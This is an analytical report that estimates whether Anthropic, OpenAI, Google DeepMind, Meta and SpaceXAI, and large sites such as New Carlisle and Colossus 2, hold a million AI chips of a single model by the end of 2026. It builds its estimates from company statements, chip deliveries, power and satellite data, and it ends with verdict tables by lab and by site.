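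In the summary of its announcement, Amazon describes Claude as "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips", but in the main text it gives the million as an expectation for December. Amazon may have updated the summary later or worded it loosely from the start. The announcement is also imprecise about the number of UltraServers, the 64-chip units that make up Rainier. Amazon writes of "tens of thousands" of them, but ten thousand would hold 640,000 chips, and half a million chips fill fewer than 8,000.

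Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer who leads the design of Trainium, told Albergotti that Rainier has roughly a gigawatt of power and a potential 1,300 exaflops, or 1,300 billion billion operations per second. Both figures are consistent with a million Trainium2 chips, which would perform 1,299 exaflops at 1,299 teraFLOP per second each and need about 0.87 GW of IT power, or 1.05 GW with cooling and other overhead. The match shows that Amazon counts chips in the same unit as Epoch AI does, but the chips may not all have been running in October, because "potential" may refer to the finished cluster.

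Amazon's deliveries make the October claim doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that about 750,000 Trainium2 chips had been delivered worldwide by mid-2025 and 1.4 million by the end of the year. If deliveries were steady, the total was about 1.18 million at the end of October. Anthropic would have needed 85% of those chips to have a million in use, and more if some were not yet installed. By the end of December, it would have needed 71%.

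Most likely, Rainier had nearly half a million chips in October, and the million was a target for December that included other sites. Osipov reported it this way for the investment site Oninvest, writing that Anthropic was leasing 500,000 chips at Rainier and would expand to more than a million there and in Amazon's other data centers.

Anthropic's statement of April 2026 is much clearer. It says "we currently use over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude", which is a present-tense claim about a named chip model from the company using it. When Amazon announced the same agreement, it still described Rainier as a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and did not mention the million. That passage closely follows Amazon's October text and probably describes Rainier at launch, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic's figure.

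#### Checking the claim

Amazon had received enough Trainium2 chips for the claim to be true. It had taken delivery of 1.4 million by early February, which left more than ten weeks to install them before 20 April. A million is 71% of that total, or less if Amazon received more chips in the meantime. Anthropic could plausibly have had that share, since it is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, but the total alone doesn't prove that it did.

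Epoch AI's site estimates are closer to a direct check. They add up to slightly more than a million Trainium2 chips in Indiana and Mississippi at the end of 2025. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user in Indiana, and thinks Anthropic is likely the only user of the Mississippi site, though this is less obvious.

A lower number follows from Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's whole fleet. The model's median for the end of 2025 is 1,377 MW of IT power, of which Trainium2 takes 52%:

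1,377 MW × 0.52 ÷ 871 W per chip ≈ 820,000 chips

Trainium2's share of the power could be from 35% to 70%, which gives 550,000 to 1.1 million chips at the same total power. A million chips would need a 63% share. On this evidence, Anthropic had probably not quite reached a million by 31 December 2025, though it may have.

New capacity in 2026 should have closed any gap to a million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic expected "significant Trainium2 capacity" in the second quarter. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year, or about 300,000 chips if all of it was Trainium2. With the roughly 700,000 already there, Indiana alone would have had about a million by mid-2026.

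None of these checks is fully independent of the two companies. Amazon sells Anthropic the capacity and has also invested in it, putting in $8 billion before April and another $5 billion with the new agreement. Both companies benefit from reporting a large number. Epoch AI's site estimates rely partly on company statements. The fleet model takes Trainium2's share from those site estimates, so the two are not independent evidence. Its figure for total power comes from OpenAI's memo about its rival Anthropic.

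SemiAnalysis estimated from its own satellite-based model that Amazon had well over a gigawatt of data center capacity for Anthropic in the final stages of construction. One gigawatt, including cooling and overhead, is enough for about 960,000 Trainium2 chips. This estimate relies less on the companies' chip counts, but it measures buildings, and a finished building may not have its chips yet.

Anthropic also does not specify whether its million Trainium2 chips include those that serve Claude to customers of Bedrock, Amazon's own platform. Sales through cloud platforms took roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. If they took the same share of its Trainium2 chips, and the total in April was barely above a million, Anthropic had only about 900,000 for its own services. The chips that arrived in the second quarter would have made up the difference.

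The evidence strongly supports a count above a million during 2026. Anthropic's statement is specific, the supply was sufficient, and the estimates below a million are for a date almost four months earlier. It is less certain whether Anthropic had already passed a million when 2026 began.

#### Trainium3

Anthropic is unlikely to also be using a million Trainium3 chips by the end of 2026. It expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online during the year. Most of this must be new capacity, since the million chips it already had need 0.87 GW. The full amount could power about 1.1 million chips if each used as much power as a Trainium2. But part of it is for Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic expected large numbers of Trainium3 chips only later in the year.

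Amazon's installation rate supports the same conclusion. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud chief, said at the company's conference in December 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year of all makes. Amazon also plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. If it is already installing Nvidia chips at that rate of 1 million a year, about 1.25 million a year remain for Trainium, or roughly 600,000 in half a year across all customers.

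### Anthropic's plan for a million TPUs

Anthropic also announced, on 23 October 2025, that it would expand its use of Google Cloud, "including up to one million TPUs" (Google's chips). It valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have "access to up to one million TPU chips".

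Neither company said which TPU generation the million chips would be. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood, Google's name for the TPU v7, but only as part of the range of chips on offer. They also gave no date for the million, as the 2026 date applies only to the gigawatt. "Up to" and "access" describe a maximum, so Anthropic could use far fewer chips. It is also unclear whether the million includes the TPUs Anthropic already had.

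The gigawatt figure suggests that the plan never included a million v7s in 2026. A million v7s equal 2.3 million H100e, so running them on one gigawatt of IT power would require 2,300 H100e per megawatt, almost twice what Nvidia's GB200 delivers. Epoch AI estimates an average of 1,009 H100e per megawatt for Google's TPUs since the v5. At that average, a gigawatt would power about 440,000 v7s. The v7 is probably more efficient than the average, and "well over a gigawatt" may mean 1.5 GW, so the number could be considerably higher. Still, a million v7s would probably take more than a year to arrive. A million v6e chips would run on a gigawatt, because each is equivalent to only 0.9 H100e.

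Since October 2025 the plan has become a firmer commitment, though in dollars rather than chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion over the contract's term, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, that is about $15.8 billion a year. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, this would pay for about 1.2 million H100e, or some 520,000 v7s. At $1, it would pay for about 780,000 v7s. Payments probably start low and rise as Google delivers capacity, so the number for 2026 should be smaller. However, Anthropic can buy more than the minimum.

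Other TPU contracts add little capacity in 2026. In April Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, which it expected to start coming online in 2027. The Broadcom leases, which provide only some of their capacity in 2026, seem to be part of Anthropic Direct, the company's programme to set up its own data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic began signing purchase and lease agreements for the programme around 30 September 2026, which leaves about three months to install equipment before the end of the year.

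Anthropic's stock-market filing does not give the number of TPUs it has received, and Tom's Hardware found no split by chip family or figures in gigawatts in it, so world supply has to serve as a check. Total sales of the v7 probably passed a million by August 2026. If Broadcom continued to ship about 800,000 TPUs a quarter and most were v7s, the total was about 1.5 million, or somewhat more, by the end of September. If installation takes a quarter, those are the chips that would be running on 31 December. Anthropic would need up to two-thirds of them to have a million, and there is also demand for v7s from Google DeepMind, Google's other products and other cloud customers.

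Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have a million v7s by the end of 2026. It could have a million TPUs across all generations, because it had used TPUs for several years before the agreement, but no delivery figure confirms this.

#### Why Anthropic spreads its chips

Anthropic runs its models on four chip families: Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign each workload to suitable chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic told investors that this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and buy from it, but they also compete with it and may want the same chips for their own models.

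Analysts quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* say that moving between chip platforms is difficult, particularly for training. A lab that divides its purchases among several kinds of chip needs a larger total fleet before any one kind passes a million.

At the price Google pays, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would cover about 370,000 Nvidia GPUs, including the roughly 230,000 at Colossus 1, most of which are Hoppers. Microsoft's contract began too late in 2026 to add many more, so Anthropic is unlikely to be using close to a million of any single Nvidia model by the end of the year.

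### OpenAI's million GPUs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known claim about a million GPUs on 20 July 2025. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, he predicted that OpenAI would "cross well over 1 million GPUs brought online by the end of this year". He did not say which GPUs he meant or whether the total included chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware compared the million with the roughly 200,000 H100s at Elon Musk's AI company and concluded that OpenAI would have five times the computing power, but this follows only if the chips are equally powerful.

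OpenAI has never confirmed the number, but its disclosed power capacity makes it possible to estimate one. In its model, Epoch AI has OpenAI using about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. The ratio leaves out the older A100 and counts the GB200 and GB300 together. Converted to H100e, this gives:

OpenAI's capacity = Blackwells × (1.48 × 1.00 + 2.53) = Blackwells × 4.01

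1.74 million H100e ÷ 4.01 ≈ 430,000 Blackwells

430,000 × 1.48 ≈ 640,000 Hoppers

This comes to 1.07 million GPUs. Starting from the model's 1,950 MW of IT power gives a slightly higher total of 1.14 million, made up of 460,000 Blackwells and 680,000 Hoppers. The results differ partly because the ratio ignores the A100s, which use power but add little capacity. Altman's figure of a million was therefore about right, although neither estimate is "well over" a million.

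Counting each Blackwell die as a chip would raise the total to 1.5 million, which is closer to Altman's wording, but there is no evidence that he counted this way.

OpenAI probably did not have a million chips of one kind at the end of 2025. It cannot have had a million Blackwells, because they need about 2.09 GW of IT power and OpenAI disclosed only 1.9 GW for its whole fleet. A million Hoppers would have needed 1.45 GW, which is possible in principle, but OpenAI had only 0.6 GW a year earlier, enough for about 410,000 Hoppers. It would have had to add nearly 600,000 in 2025, using about two-thirds of its new power, in a year when Nvidia was moving to Blackwell. At the high end of Epoch AI's estimate, 2.19 million H100e, OpenAI would still have had only about 810,000 Hoppers at the same ratio.

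Nvidia's annual report provides some outside support for these estimates. It mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of that, which is consistent with Nvidia's description, but a somewhat higher or lower figure would be too.

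#### By the end of 2026

OpenAI needs about 570,000 more Blackwells to reach a million, equivalent to 1.4 million H100e of new capacity. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's budget to triple the lab's capacity, which would add much more than that. The table converts three growth rates into chip counts, assuming every added chip is a Blackwell. The last column estimates how many of the added chips would be B300s, based on the B300's 63% to 80% share of Nvidia's Blackwell sales.

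| Growth in 2026 | Capacity at end of 2026 | Blackwells added | All Blackwells | Of which B300s added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.5 million H100e | 0.69 million | 1.1 million | 0.43–0.55 million |
| Threefold | 5.2 million H100e | 1.38 million | 1.8 million | 0.87–1.10 million |
| Fourfold | 7.0 million H100e | 2.08 million | 2.5 million | 1.31–1.66 million |

Not every chip OpenAI adds will be a Blackwell. Besides its AMD and Amazon contracts, OpenAI planned to start using its own Broadcom chip later in 2026, and some of its newest Nvidia chips may be Rubins. Mint cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI intends to buy TPUs from Google, but the two companies had not settled the terms in October, so the TPUs are unlikely to matter before 2027. If capacity triples, Blackwells need to make up only 41% of the addition for their total to reach a million.

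An estimate based on Nvidia's sales rather than OpenAI's budget gives a similar result. Nvidia sold 3.8 million Blackwells in the eight months to mid-2026. If OpenAI got the use of 13% of them, it gained about 500,000, which would bring its total to more than 900,000 once they were running in the autumn. With the chips sold over the summer, OpenAI will probably have more than a million Blackwells by the end of 2026.

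It is less clear whether OpenAI will have a million B300s running by 31 December. The chance is perhaps even, and probably lower. With threefold growth, the number is close to a million only if nearly all the new chips are Blackwells. If 30% of the new capacity came from other chips, OpenAI would add 610,000 to 770,000 B300s with threefold growth and 920,000 to 1.16 million with fourfold growth. It may have had some B300s before 2026, but probably not many, because the chip was new.

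### Google DeepMind's TPUs

Google has received more than a million each of two TPU models, the v5e and the v6e. Google DeepMind uses only some of them, and neither Google nor Epoch AI has published DeepMind's share of each model. The best available substitute is Epoch AI's estimate that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's running AI capacity overall, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%.

| TPU | Delivered to Google by early November 2025 | DeepMind's part at 46% | At 32% to 67% |
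|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 2.4 million | 1.1 million | 0.8–1.6 million |
| v6e | 2.3 million | 1.1 million | 0.7–1.5 million |
| v5p | 0.66 million | 0.3 million | 0.2–0.4 million |
| v7 | 0.08 million | Below 0.1 million | Below 0.1 million |

The first two results are so close to a million that the true counts could easily be above or below it. DeepMind's share probably varies by chip. The v5e and v6e suit the consumer version of Gemini, but also search, advertising and cloud customers. If DeepMind prefers larger chips such as the v5p for training, it has a lower share of the smaller ones. Google may also have retired some of its v5e chips by the end of 2026, or moved them to other work.

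DeepMind is unlikely to use a million v7 chips in 2026. If about 1.5 million are operating worldwide at the end of the year, a 46% share would give it about 700,000. Google also has to supply Anthropic from the same output, which leaves fewer for DeepMind.

DeepMind very probably uses more than a million TPUs, if all types of TPU are counted together. The deliveries in the table add up to 5.4 million chips, and even a 32% share of those is 1.7 million.

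### Meta and SpaceXAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that Meta would end that year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. Like Altman's figure, this was a target for GPUs of all kinds. It also covered the whole company, not only its AI lab.

Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with the target of 1.3 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta held Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.84 million H100s and AMD chips equivalent to 458,000. If Meta had the same mix of Hoppers and Blackwells as OpenAI, it had about 1.14 million Nvidia chips (680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells), and AMD chips could easily make up the remaining 160,000. These estimates count chips Meta had bought, and about a quarter of its capacity was not yet running.

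Meta Superintelligence Labs had roughly half of Meta's running chips. If its mix matched the company's, it had about 260,000 Hoppers and 180,000 Blackwells. To have a million Blackwells by the end of 2026, the lab would need to triple its total capacity and use only Blackwells for the expansion. OpenAI plans growth on that scale, but Meta has given no comparable figure for its lab. Meta also buys AMD chips and makes its own. The lab probably will not pass a million Blackwells in 2026, though Meta as a whole could.

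SpaceXAI has far fewer than a million chips of any one kind. At the end of 2025, its two Colossus data centers had about 200,000 Hoppers and 140,000 Blackwells in operation. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will have computing power equivalent to 1.8 million H100s by early 2027. If all of that comes from Blackwells, the site will hold about 710,000 of them, and the 30,000 at Colossus 1 would bring the total to 740,000. SpaceXAI will have only some of these for its own use, because it rents chips to Anthropic and Google.

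### Verdicts by lab

Each verdict is for chips in use on 31 December 2026. "Planned" means that the companies have announced a million chips, but there is no evidence that the chips have arrived.

| Lab | Kind | Count or estimate | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium2 | Over 1 million in April 2026 | Disclosed by Anthropic | Reached |
| Anthropic | Trainium3 | Part of nearly 1 GW of new capacity in 2026 | Plan and installation rate | Unlikely |
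| Anthropic | All TPUs | Up to 1 million, no date | Announced in October 2025 | Planned |
| Anthropic | TPU v7 | Unknown; about 1.5 million running worldwide at end of 2026 | Estimated supply | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | Hopper | 0.64 million at end of 2025 | Estimated from power | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | Blackwell generation | 0.43 million at end of 2025; up to 1.8 million a year later if capacity triples | Estimated from power, then budget | Probable |
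| OpenAI | B300 | 0.6–1.1 million at end of 2026 if capacity triples | Budget and Nvidia's sales mix | Even chance at best |
| Google DeepMind | TPU v5e | 0.8–1.6 million from deliveries to November 2025 | Assumed share of deliveries | About even, lower if Google has retired many |
| Google DeepMind | TPU v6e | 0.7–1.5 million from deliveries to November 2025 | Assumed share of deliveries | About even |
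| Google DeepMind | TPU v7 | About 0.7 million at end of 2026 | Assumed share of estimated supply | Unlikely |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Blackwell generation | 0.18 million at end of 2025 | Assumed share and chip mix | Unlikely |
| SpaceXAI | Blackwell generation | Below 0.74 million in early 2027, including rented-out chips | Forecast for Colossus 2 | Unlikely |

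## How many chips the largest single sites hold

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the only known site that probably holds more than a million chips of one kind. It has an estimated 1.05 million Trainium2 chips, but an error of 5% could put the true count below a million. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing capacity than New Carlisle but only about 580,000 GPUs. Companies seldom publish chip counts for single sites, so most of the evidence comes from satellite images, permits and a few remarks by executives.

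### Estimating a site from outside

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. From above, an AI data center can be distinguished from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Repeated images of a site show when workers clear the land, finish the roofs and install the equipment.

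Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans and their diameter:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

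The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. On one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

Permits can also indicate a site's power. Companies usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the generators' number and size. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, although some of the largest AI data centers have much less. If a company has disclosed the number and model of its chips, Epoch AI multiplies the number by the power per chip, which is more reliable than counting fans.

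For most sites the calculation runs the other way:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

Estimating a site's chip count from its power requires knowing the chip model. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that the building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. A wrong assumption can make the count wrong even when the power is right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its data, records such a case at Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China. Until 6 November 2026, the estimate was about 100,700 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI then changed it to a mix of four models, with Nvidia H20s making up almost half of the chips. The power estimate changed by 1%, but the estimated number of chips rose to about 173,000 and the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%.

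Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For computing capacity, *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives an 80% range of a factor of 1.3 for sites that set a size record and 1.5 for others. At a factor of 1.5, an estimate of one million has an 80% range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million.

It is also hard to tell from above whether a finished building is running. In the data behind Cottier's article, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio held about 760,000 H100e in late May 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, lists 419,000 for the same month. The earlier figure was 1.8 times the later one, an error outside even the wider range. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of six neighbouring buildings, although five had looked structurally complete in May.

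### New Carlisle, Indiana

New Carlisle is the largest site of Amazon's Project Rainier. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that it had 818,000 H100e and 1,037 MW of IT power as of 19 October 2026. Amazon cools the buildings with outside air, and no large fans are visible from above, so Epoch AI can't use the cooling model. It relies instead on permits, images of the buildings and generators, and third-party reports.

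Two divisions convert these figures into Trainium2 chips:

818,000 H100e ÷ 0.656 H100e per chip ≈ 1.25 million chips

1,037 MW ÷ 871 W per chip ≈ 1.19 million chips

Both divisions should give the same result if every chip were a Trainium2. Splitting Epoch AI's timeline into building phases shows why they differ.

| Buildings | Estimated opening | IT power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt | Trainium2 chips |
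|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | June 2025 | 398 MW | 300,000 | 754 | 457,000 |
| 8–11 | December 2025 | 228 MW | 171,000 | 750 | 261,000 |
| 12–16 | March 2026 | 284 MW | 215,000 | 757 | 327,000 |
| 17–18 | October 2026 | 127 MW | 132,000 | 1,039 | Probably none |
| 19–32 | March 2028 | 888 MW | 928,000 | 1,045 | None (Trainium3) |

Epoch AI says it based its estimates for buildings 19–32 on Trainium3. Buildings 17 and 18 have almost the same computing capacity per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have assumed Trainium3 there too, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2. Excluding these two buildings lowers the count to about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips.

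The two buildings would hold at most 146,000 Trainium3 chips if each chip drew as much power as a Trainium2, and fewer if it draws more. The buildings may not be running yet, since their generators and cooling equipment were still incomplete in the latest satellite image, from 3 June. Epoch AI estimated the October opening from how long earlier buildings took.

The Indiana site would therefore still have more than a million Trainium2 chips if only the newest buildings contain Trainium3. The count would fall below a million if buildings 12–16 also contain Trainium3, because the first 11 buildings hold only about 720,000 chips. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud chief, plans to install Trainium3 in Indiana, but buildings 12–16 probably opened too early for it. They were ready around March 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected most of the year's growth in Trainium3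 output to come in the second half.

### Amazon's statements about New Carlisle

The best independent evidence comes from an October 2025 interview, quoted by Epoch AI, in which Garman said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. By Epoch AI's timeline, seven buildings were open then, which gives an average of about 71,000 chips per building. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 65,000. At 71,000 per building, 16 buildings would hold 1.14 million chips. The total would fall below a million only if the average were under 62,500.

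Press reports disagree about where the half million chips were. SiliconANGLE (2025) placed nearly 500,000 in seven buildings on the campus, which agrees with Garman. Data Centre Magazine said they were spread across data centers in the United States, and a source told Albergotti that Rainier spanned Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. If the half million included chips in other states, the density at New Carlisle was lower than Garman's remark implies. But Garman named the state and runs the business that owns the chips, so his account deserves more weight.

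SiliconANGLE also expected the campus to pass a million chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon had set that target for all the Trainium2 chips running Claude, not for one campus. Eleven buildings were open by the end of December, enough for 720,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate or 790,000 at Garman's density. According to PPC Land's *AWS activates Project Rainier with 500,000 Trainium2 chips*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on 30 October 2025 about a cluster with "500,000 plus chips going to 1 million". He gave no date for reaching a million in that remark, and "cluster" could mean the campus or the whole project.

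The planned size of the campus is a rough check on the power estimate. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon would add 23 buildings to the first seven, bringing the campus to more than 2.2 GW, or about 73 MW per building. If that includes cooling and other overhead, dividing by Epoch AI's default factor of 1.2 for Amazon gives 61 MW of IT power per building. Epoch AI's projection for the finished campus works out to 60 MW per building.

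### The other Rainier sites

Two other Amazon sites, both in Mississippi, are likely part of Rainier. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* estimates that Canton has 284 MW of IT power, enough for 326,000 Trainium2 chips, in five buildings that have been operating since about June 2025. *Amazon Ridgeland*, also from Epoch AI, estimates 228 MW, or about 260,000 chips, in four buildings that opened around May 2026. Epoch AI calls Anthropic's use of both sites speculative.

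Neither site is close to a million chips, but both affect the count at New Carlisle because they draw on the same supply. The three sites together would hold about 1.63 million Trainium2 chips by mid-May 2026. Amazon had received 1.4 million by early February, and deliveries in the second half of 2025 averaged roughly 108,000 a month. If deliveries continued at that rate, Amazon would have received about 1.75 million by mid-May. The three sites would need 93% of those, leaving about 120,000 for every other Trainium2 site and customer.

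Such a concentration is possible, but it seems too high. Epoch AI has overestimated Trainium2 volumes from Rainier sites before, and its world total was 1.8 times the figure Amazon later disclosed. Some buildings may be partly empty, or Ridgeland may contain other chips.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, but that total doesn't establish how many were at any single site. The first 11 buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the five at Canton could together have provided 1.04 million to 1.11 million, even if the five newer buildings at New Carlisle were still empty.

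Applying Cottier's factor of 1.3 to the estimate of 1.05 million gives a range of 0.8 million to 1.36 million. That range alone puts the chance that New Carlisle has passed a million Trainium2 chips at only slightly better than even. Garman's figure raises the chance, tight supply lowers it, and Amazon has had the rest of 2026 to fill any empty halls, so the chance for the end of 2026 is perhaps two in three. It is higher if both Trainium models are counted together, since buildings 17 and 18 would add to the total.

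### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, holds only about 230,000 GPUs of mixed models, far short of a million of any one kind. TensorFeed puts the site's power at roughly 300 MW.

Colossus 2 is larger, and the chip counts for it are unusually good. In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX gave the number of processors and their power for three phases of construction. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate when each phase was complete.

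| Chips | Power in the filing | Estimated completion | Site total after this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | October 2025 | 278,000 H100e |
| 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | April 2026 | 556,000 H100e |
| At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | June 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e |

The phases add up to at least 440,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e each, they have the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s.

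The last phase is less certain than the others because SpaceX described it as a future expansion. Epoch AI judged it complete by mid-June because the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. The full phase would bring the site to 946 MW, so part of it may have started later.

Colossus 2 has apparently grown since then. Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by IT power in early November, but its latest ranking puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. Each chip in the filing's two GB300 phases accounts for about 2,070 to 2,280 W of IT power. At that rate, the additional 300 MW would support 130,000 to 145,000 more GB300s, bringing the site to 570,000 to 585,000 GPUs and nearly 1.5 million H100e. About 110,000 of the GPUs are GB200s, so the site would have at most 475,000 of one kind.

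### Musk's 550,000 chips

Elon Musk's count for Colossus 2, "550k GB200s & GB300s", could refer to single GPUs or to boards with two GPUs each. Some outlets assumed he meant boards and reported more than a million GPUs there.

SpaceX's filing settles the question because it gives power as well as a count. For the GB200s at Colossus 2, the calculation is:

210 MW ÷ 110,000 processors ≈ 1,909 W per processor

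SpaceX must be counting single GPUs, not boards or dies. Epoch AI estimates that a server needs about 1,833 W for each GB200 GPU, so a board with two GPUs would need about 3,670 W. At that rate, 110,000 boards would draw around 400 MW, almost twice the power in the filing. If SpaceX were counting dies, the power in the filing would come to over 3,800 W for each GPU package, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

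Colossus 2 as a whole also has too little power for the higher reading of Musk's number, 1.1 million GPUs. At 2,090 W each, those GPUs would need about 2.3 GW of IT power. The site has a little over half of that, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 1.53 GW in early 2027.

A count of 550,000 single GPUs fits much better. It lies between the 440,000 in the filing's three phases and the 570,000 to 585,000 implied by the latest power estimate. It is also consistent with Epoch AI's earlier forecast of 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026, since 550,000 chips at 2.53 H100e each give 1.39 million.

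### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's largest site, at Abilene, Texas, has about 400,000 chips in eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that these chips have the computing capacity of 1,019,000 H100s. Each building has about 50,400 GPUs, enough to fill 700 racks of 72. The first two buildings contain about 101,000 B200s, and Epoch AI counts 302,400 B300s in the other six.

Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around 1 November, based on how long a similar building took.

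Abilene is also a useful test of the method. Epoch AI had compared six estimates of the total power per building, including cooling, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. After Oracle's statement, it reduced its projection of the site's IT power by only 2%, from 843 to 824 MW. But Crusoe, the site's developer, had already published power figures for Abilene, so the result doesn't show that Epoch AI could do as well at a site with less public information.

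The number of GPUs in these eight buildings is unlikely to grow much. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has taken the adjacent 900 MW site.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites and Meta's Prometheus

Microsoft has opened two of its Fairwater data centers, which OpenAI probably shares. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that four buildings hold the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, or about 304,000 B200s. The estimate draws on the cooling equipment, drone images and Microsoft's disclosure that the site uses GB200s.

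Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists the equivalent of 446,000 H100s, or about 176,000 B200s, in the one building that has opened. The site should reach about 350,000 B200s when a second building opens, which Epoch AI expects in February 2027. Microsoft has spoken of "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

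Meta built Prometheus from ordinary data centers, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. The latest estimate of its capacity is 770,000 H100 equivalents, or about 304,000 B300s. This assumes that two gas power plants were fully running by 30 November 2026, a date Epoch AI took from project documents. Drone images from September showed that one plant had all its turbines, but they were not yet running. The most recent figure with direct evidence is about 212,000 chips on 31 August.

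The table combines Epoch AI's latest estimates for these sites. The chip counts for New Carlisle, Canton, Ridgeland, Fairwater and Prometheus are each site's H100 equivalents (H100e) divided by the H100e value of one chip. The Trainium2 count for New Carlisle excludes buildings 17 and 18.

| Site | Chip model | Estimated chips | H100e | IT power | Date of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Trainium2 | 1.05 million, plus up to 146,000 Trainium3 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | October 2026 |
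| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | GB300 and GB200 | 570,000–585,000 | About 1.5 million | 1,246 MW | About December 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | B300 and B200 | 403,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | November 2026 |
| Canton (Amazon) | Trainium2 | 326,000 | 214,000 | 284 MW | June 2025 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | B200 | 304,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW | June 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | B300 | 304,000 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 30 November 2026 |
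| Ridgeland (Amazon) | Trainium2 | 260,000 | 171,000 | 228 MW | May 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | B200 | 176,000 | 446,000 | 369 MW | April 2026 |

Ordinary estimation error would not bring any of the Nvidia sites to a million GPUs. If Colossus 2 had 1.5 times as many GPUs as estimated, it would still have fewer than 900,000, split between two models.

### Google's sites and unknown ones

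Google's largest known site by computing capacity is Pryor (North) in Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100e in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google has been filling new buildings with the TPU v6e and v7. Pryor would hold about 700,000 chips if all were v6e, or about 280,000 if all were v7. It probably has a mixture, so the count of either model should not be near a million. For comparison, Epoch AI counts about 125,600 TPU v7s at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses.

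An older Google site with a million TPU v5e chips is harder to rule out, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But such a site would hold more than 40% of all the v5e chips Google ever received, and Google spreads its TPUs over more than a dozen sites.

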